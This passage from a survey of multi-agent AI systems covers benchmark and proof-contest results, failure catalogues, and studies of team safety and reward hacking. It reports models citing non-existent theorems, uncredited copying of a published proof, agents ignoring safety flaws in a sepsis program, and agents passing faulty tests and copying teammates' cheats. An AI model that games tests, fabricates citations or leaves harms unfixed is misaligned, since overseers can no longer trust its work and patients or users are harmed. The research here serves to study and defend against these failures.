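| BrowseComp | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |

OpenAI also ran sixteen agents on BrowseComp and SEC-Bench Pro. It reports that adding agents gave better results in less time, but it plotted the scores without listing exact numbers.

Total computing was not equal. OpenAI describes Ultra as using more tokens to get better and faster results, and it measures time by following the root agent while the others work in parallel. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a team helps when time is short, but, as with Anthropic's web-application harness, it is not good evidence that a team is the best use of the same computing budget. The gains are small enough for the difference in computing to matter, since the team solved only about three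 more of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks.

Using a team of agents also affects what the user sees. In the code example in OpenAI's developer guide *Multi-agent*, three subagents review a proposed change to a program, and the code keeps only the root agent's final answer. The user learns of a problem that a subagent finds only if the root agent includes it in that answer.

### The second First Proof round

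In a better test of a harness, the harness and the model it calls get the same problems, and experts grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. *First Proof Second Batch* reports such a test, run between March and June 2026. Unlike in the first round, the organisers ran all the systems themselves, and 30 expert referees graded the answers.

Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Before the contest, they tried the problems on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and the ordinary GPT-5.5, with a limit of 30 minutes. None solved any of the problems. The organisers did not try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at this stage, because OpenAI did not offer it with a guarantee that it would keep no data.

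Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them without human help. It could call only publicly available models, but there was no limit on tokens. The organisers accepted four entries:

- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro worked alone, with a short prompt that asked for a complete and rigorous proof and the highest reasoning setting.
- ProofCouncil, from a team led by ETH Zurich, mainly called GPT-5.5 Pro, but also GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.
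- The Moonshot harness, from UCLA, called only GPT-5.5 Pro.
- Momus, from Princeton, called only Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Two or three referees graded each answer under a random animal name. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. The first two grades counted as a pass. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust any mathematician in the field to fix it without a second review. Bad writing or missing citations could not lower a correct proof's grade below minor revisions.

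| Problem | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | ProofCouncil | Moonshot | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Reject | Minor | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Reject | Flawless | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | Flawless | No answer | Flawless | Reject |
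| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Flawless | Minor | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Reject | Major | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Major | Reject | Reject |
| **Passes** | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cost** | $117 | $3,186 | $4,799 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil's cost covers only nine problems because it gave no answer to Problem 6, where OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. The organisers think it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have earned the top grade on that problem, as the model it mainly calls did.

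The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor predictor of how well the systems would do on it. Problem 6 took its two authors four to five months of serious effort, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, which took Larry Guth about two weeks at a third of his working time.

### Citations in place of proofs

The referees often found that an answer covered the routine parts in great detail and skipped the hardest step. All five of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failed answers did this, and each gave a citation in place of the missing argument. On Problem 4, it cited a theorem from one of Guth's papers that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. On Problem 5, it cited a real result but claimed that it holds everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. The referee thought a non-expert would struggle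 to find this error.

The harnesses tried to check citations but still made many citation mistakes. Moonshot's answer to Problem 3 relied on two lemmas that don't seem to appear in the sources it cited, and one of them is false. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its answer on a very similar pair of lemmas, also citing sources that don't contain them. The harness seems to have inherited this weakness from the model, since its checks relied on the same model.

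Many correct answers did not credit the work they drew on. Problem 2 was a variant of a result that Richard Schwartz had recently published, and all three systems that solved it translated his proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line, even using the same letters as labels, without citing it. Both referees flagged this, and the organisers write that a journal would probably have rejected such a paper immediately, but the answer passed under the rules.

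Momus made more basic errors. It tried to prove false statements on Problems 1 and 8, and it worked from an invented definition on Problem 10. Its developers report that a technical fault corrupted at least four of its model calls, so its score may understate what the design can do.

### What the harnesses added

Moonshot's answers passed on the same five problems as those of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, at 41 times the cost. Its answer to Problem 8 was better than the single model's, but its answers to Problems 7 and 10 were worse. So this test provides no evidence that the harness improved on its model.

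The case for ProofCouncil is stronger. Of the nine problems it answered, it passed six and the single model passed four. That two-problem lead could easily be luck, since each system ran only once. If the two systems were equally good and differed on two problems, one or the other would win both half the time.

The referees' comments are more persuasive than the count. ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 5 used a new approach and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human solution did. Problem 3 is to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds, and the full answer is unknown. The single model gave a purported proof for every probability up to one third. ProofCouncil's answer covered only certain families of values, one of them apparently new, and its proofs for those were correct. On Problem 4, ProofCouncil marked the main result as unproved, while the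 single model invented a theorem. At least on these problems, ProofCouncil seems to have been better at identifying what it had not proved.

ProofCouncil's spending also suggests this. It spent an average of $54 per problem on the four the single model also solved, and $594 per problem on the five the single model failed. It apparently detected when an easy problem was finished and kept working on the others. Moonshot's spending differed much less, at about $390 for each problem it solved and $570 for each one it didn't.

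Momus is harder to judge. It passed one of the ten problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved none of them in the preliminary tests, but those tests allowed only 30 minutes. The problem Momus passed was also the easiest for the other systems, all of which passed it.

The organisers conclude that a harness can improve on its model, but at a substantial cost. ProofCouncil cost about $1,500 for each additional problem solved. This may still be cheap for research, since Problem 5 took its three authors four to five weeks. But the same money could have paid for about 27 attempts at every problem by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The organisers did not test this, and a verifier would still have had to choose among the attempts, including some that presented an invented theorem as an established one.

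## When agents in a team check one another

The harnesses in the previous section cost up to 41 times as much as the model they called, so their scores mix the effects of teamwork and extra spending. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, separated these effects by giving single agents and teams the same tools, task prompts and total computing budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks.

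### One agent against four kinds of team

In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator that divides the task, checks the other agents' outputs and combines them. In a decentralised team, the agents debate one another's answers. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, and its members also message one another directly. The table gives average success rates for a single agent and for the independent and centralised teams. Some of these rates were calculated from the relative changes reported in the paper.

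| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Software issues | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Across all the benchmarks and team structures, the average relative change from using a team was −0.3%, but there was a large gain in finance and a large loss in Minecraft. Financial analysis is naturally easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three short steps in a fixed order. The teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and the messages between them used up budget that a single agent would have used for the task.

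Centralised teams beat independent ones on five of the six benchmarks. The independent teams had no orchestrator dividing or checking their work, so the division of work probably accounts for some of this advantage. But centralised teams also made fewer errors of the kinds a checker could catch. Self-contradictions fell from 16.8% in independent teams to 9.1% in centralised ones, and omissions of something already established fell from 24.1% to 8.3%. Hybrid teams, which combined both kinds of communication, had coordination failures such as misread messages 12.4% of the time, while centralised teams had them 1.8% of the time.

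The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. They can't be multiples of the task failure rate, because a single agent already failed about 53% of the time. By the paper's success rates, independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as one agent, and centralised teams about as often as one agent. The definition is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that independent teams have no coordination failures. Error amplification did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination.

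Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This held for 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks. However, the link between a single agent's score and the effect of team size was no longer statistically significant when the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks. In a small exception to the pattern, debating teams scored 66% on office tasks, where one agent scored 63%.

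### A catalogue of team failures

Kim and colleagues based their classification of errors on MAST, a 2025 catalogue of fourteen kinds of failure in three groups: flawed system design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. MAST was developed from a close reading of about 150 runs, and annotators applied its labels consistently, with a kappa of 0.88. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that a language model given the same labels matched the experts with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77.

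The verification group includes agents that stop too early as well as those that check badly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents in which the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another case in the paper, the agents criticised one another's forecasts, and the criticism suppressed a correct minority view.

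A check is also useless if nobody acts on it. *Ask Your Advisor* applied MAST to newer agents that can consult a stronger model. Verification failures were still common on SWE-bench in every arrangement, and the agent often ignored the advice when it didn't control the timing of the consultation. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) proposes deriving a new list of failures from each system's own logs, because a general list can't cover that system's tools and roles. MAST was still a strong baseline in the paper's experiments.

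*Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) turns the catalogue into a checklist for a verifier. An LLM judge reads a run, checks it for the fourteen failures and scores its progress. If the judge finds a problem, the system returns to the step where it occurred, adds a suggestion to the next agent's prompt and lets the team continue for a few steps before judging again. With GPT-5.4 mini, the original teams solved 59 of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and the repair system solved another 40.

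The researchers checked the answers against the benchmark's key and applied the repairs only to runs that had failed. The system therefore could not spoil a correct answer, whereas GPT-4 did spoil correct answers when it criticised its own graph colourings. A simpler method, in which the model reasons about the failed run and tries again from a chosen point, repaired 27 of the same failures, so the search and the checklist together accounted for about 13 more repairs. The benefit in ordinary use would depend on how often the judge objected to good work.

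### When safety is nobody's task

Teams can also fail because each agent does its own part and none checks the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured this with tasks in which a safety goal conflicts with a business goal. In the main task, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of them septic, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% pushes the average cost above $1,000. No program can meet both goals on this data, so the agents have to choose between them.

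The researchers compared one agent with a team of a project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The manager split the project into eight modules and assigned one to each coder. On a sepsis detection task, the Claude Mythos Preview team's programs had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to trade views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A model's behavior alone, or in a team on another task, therefore predicts poorly how a team of its copies will behave.

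Srinivasan and colleagues found that having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap. They tried assigning each coder a reviewer, having the coders review each other, and sending everything to the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap either.

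Two other changes worked better. In one, the manager named a single coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over five models.

| Change to the team | Sepsis | News recommender |
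|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Specification and lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Neither the group chat's gain on the sepsis task nor the safety lead's gain on the recommender was statistically significant. Only the combination of group chat and safety lead did well on both tasks.

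To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the logs and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. On the sepsis task, teams did each of these less often. Agents who noticed a problem sometimes said that someone else should fix it, argued that it didn't need fixing, or ignored it. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. After the researchers controlled for these behaviours, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4. The lead helped mostly by restoring these behaviours. The specification hardly changed them, but seems to have made the coders more cautious within their own modules.

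The explanation fits the recommender much less well, since the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage there. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the testing and fixing, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the difference. The model that labelled the logs was also given each run's final score, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

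These results suggest why review did so little. A reviewer could approve a module or ask its author for changes, but the danger came from how the modules worked together. The safety lead could test the whole system and fix any part of it. Giving every coder the same task and power didn't reliably close the gap, so it seems to matter that one particular agent has the job.

### A verdict that teammates can see

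In those experiments the agents checked too little. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies what happens when a check is faulty and everyone can see its verdicts. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and preregistered them, fixing the design and predictions in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were instructed not to cheat on the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the faulty test or report the fault. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models that didn't know which condition an agent was in then confirmed or rejected the flags.

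Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic label marked this code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also planted identical records at random, and 81 of 84 agents copied the accepted cheat. The random test matters because cheats will appear first on the problems where cheating is easiest, which could skew the first comparison.

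In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the verifier accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding a line to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer replaced the automatic labels and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record (34%) still cheated. That rate is far below 94% but far above the rate for agents working alone.

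Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, which would explain why changing only the label changed their behaviour so much. The record also gives them a working method, because even a rejected cheat shows how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. The second explanation accounts for why agents copied rejected work, and suggests that a better verdict can't entirely undo the effect of showing them the candidate.

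Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it already had an accepted label. Cheating also spread without labels in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. It rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the spread depends a good deal on the task.

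### What this does to the formulas

The success formula for one judge and K generators assumes that candidates are independent, but models often make the same errors even when they work separately. Seeing a verdict can also correlate the errors of agents that would otherwise have made different ones.

Suppose ten agents work one after another, and each cheats 4% of the time if it has seen no accepted cheat and 94% of the time if it has. Teams whose agents can't see one another's work will average 0.4 cheats, compared with 1.9 for teams with a shared record. About two thirds of the teams with a shared record will have no cheats and the rest will average between five and six, so a test of a few teams could easily miss the problem.

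The precision of the accepted work can fall sharply even if the verifier still accepts each kind of candidate at the same rate. Suppose 60% of candidates are correct, 36% are ordinary failures and 4% exploit a flaw in the tests. The tests accept 90% of the correct candidates, 5% of the ordinary failures and every exploit, so precision is 90%. If agents then copy one accepted exploit in 94% of later candidates, precision falls to about 3%. Measuring the verifier on the original mix would not have predicted this drop.

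The effect would probably be smaller on most tasks. No honest solution could pass in Vaid's problems, but a team that sees plenty of correct work accepted has less reason to copy a cheat. Still, any system that feeds accepted work back to its generators has some of this dependence. AlphaEvolve, for example, builds its prompts from high-scoring programs.

### Where teams help, and how to keep their errors apart

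Teams help most when work divides into many separate searches. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter decided which flaws were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, this team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents. Inside those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so running both methods would have found more than running either alone. The team's main advantage seems to have been its freedom to choose where to search.

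As a team grows, the overhead of adding agents eventually outweighs their contribution. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and got worse with more. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens on application development in teams of about eight, although token use doesn't measure the quality of the result.

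Giving agents separate contexts can reduce the influence of one agent's bad example on the next. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents solved a first problem and then a second one with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the effect disappeared, and the figures were 39% and 32%.

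Copies of a model can still make the same choices when each starts with a fresh context. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same project at the same time, 18 of them gave their first branch of the code the same name. Separating agents also leaves each one knowing less, which can make their decisions worse. Anthropic had groups of four agents make decisions such as whom to hire. Each agent had some facts the others lacked, and the facts they all had pointed to the wrong option. Most models' groups chose correctly 17 to 36% of the time, while one agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups using Mythos 5, a stronger model, reached about 85%. To judge independently, a verifier may be better off without the other agents' opinions, but it still needs the evidence.

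Using a different model does not always help. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points below teams of only the stronger model, while those that debated gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that cheating can pass from one company's model to another's. A separate verifier reduced the cheating but also rejected some genuine solutions.

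Some models resist copying cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But in Hu and colleagues' tests, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's maker is a weak predictor of whether it will resist.

A verifier can sometimes be the same model as the agents it checks. The reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats was GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model as the agents that went on to copy them. It could recognise a cheat when its only task was to judge one. The weak point was the record, which passed the rejected code on to the next agent. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before then. It is not yet known whether deleting rejected work from the record would stop the spread.
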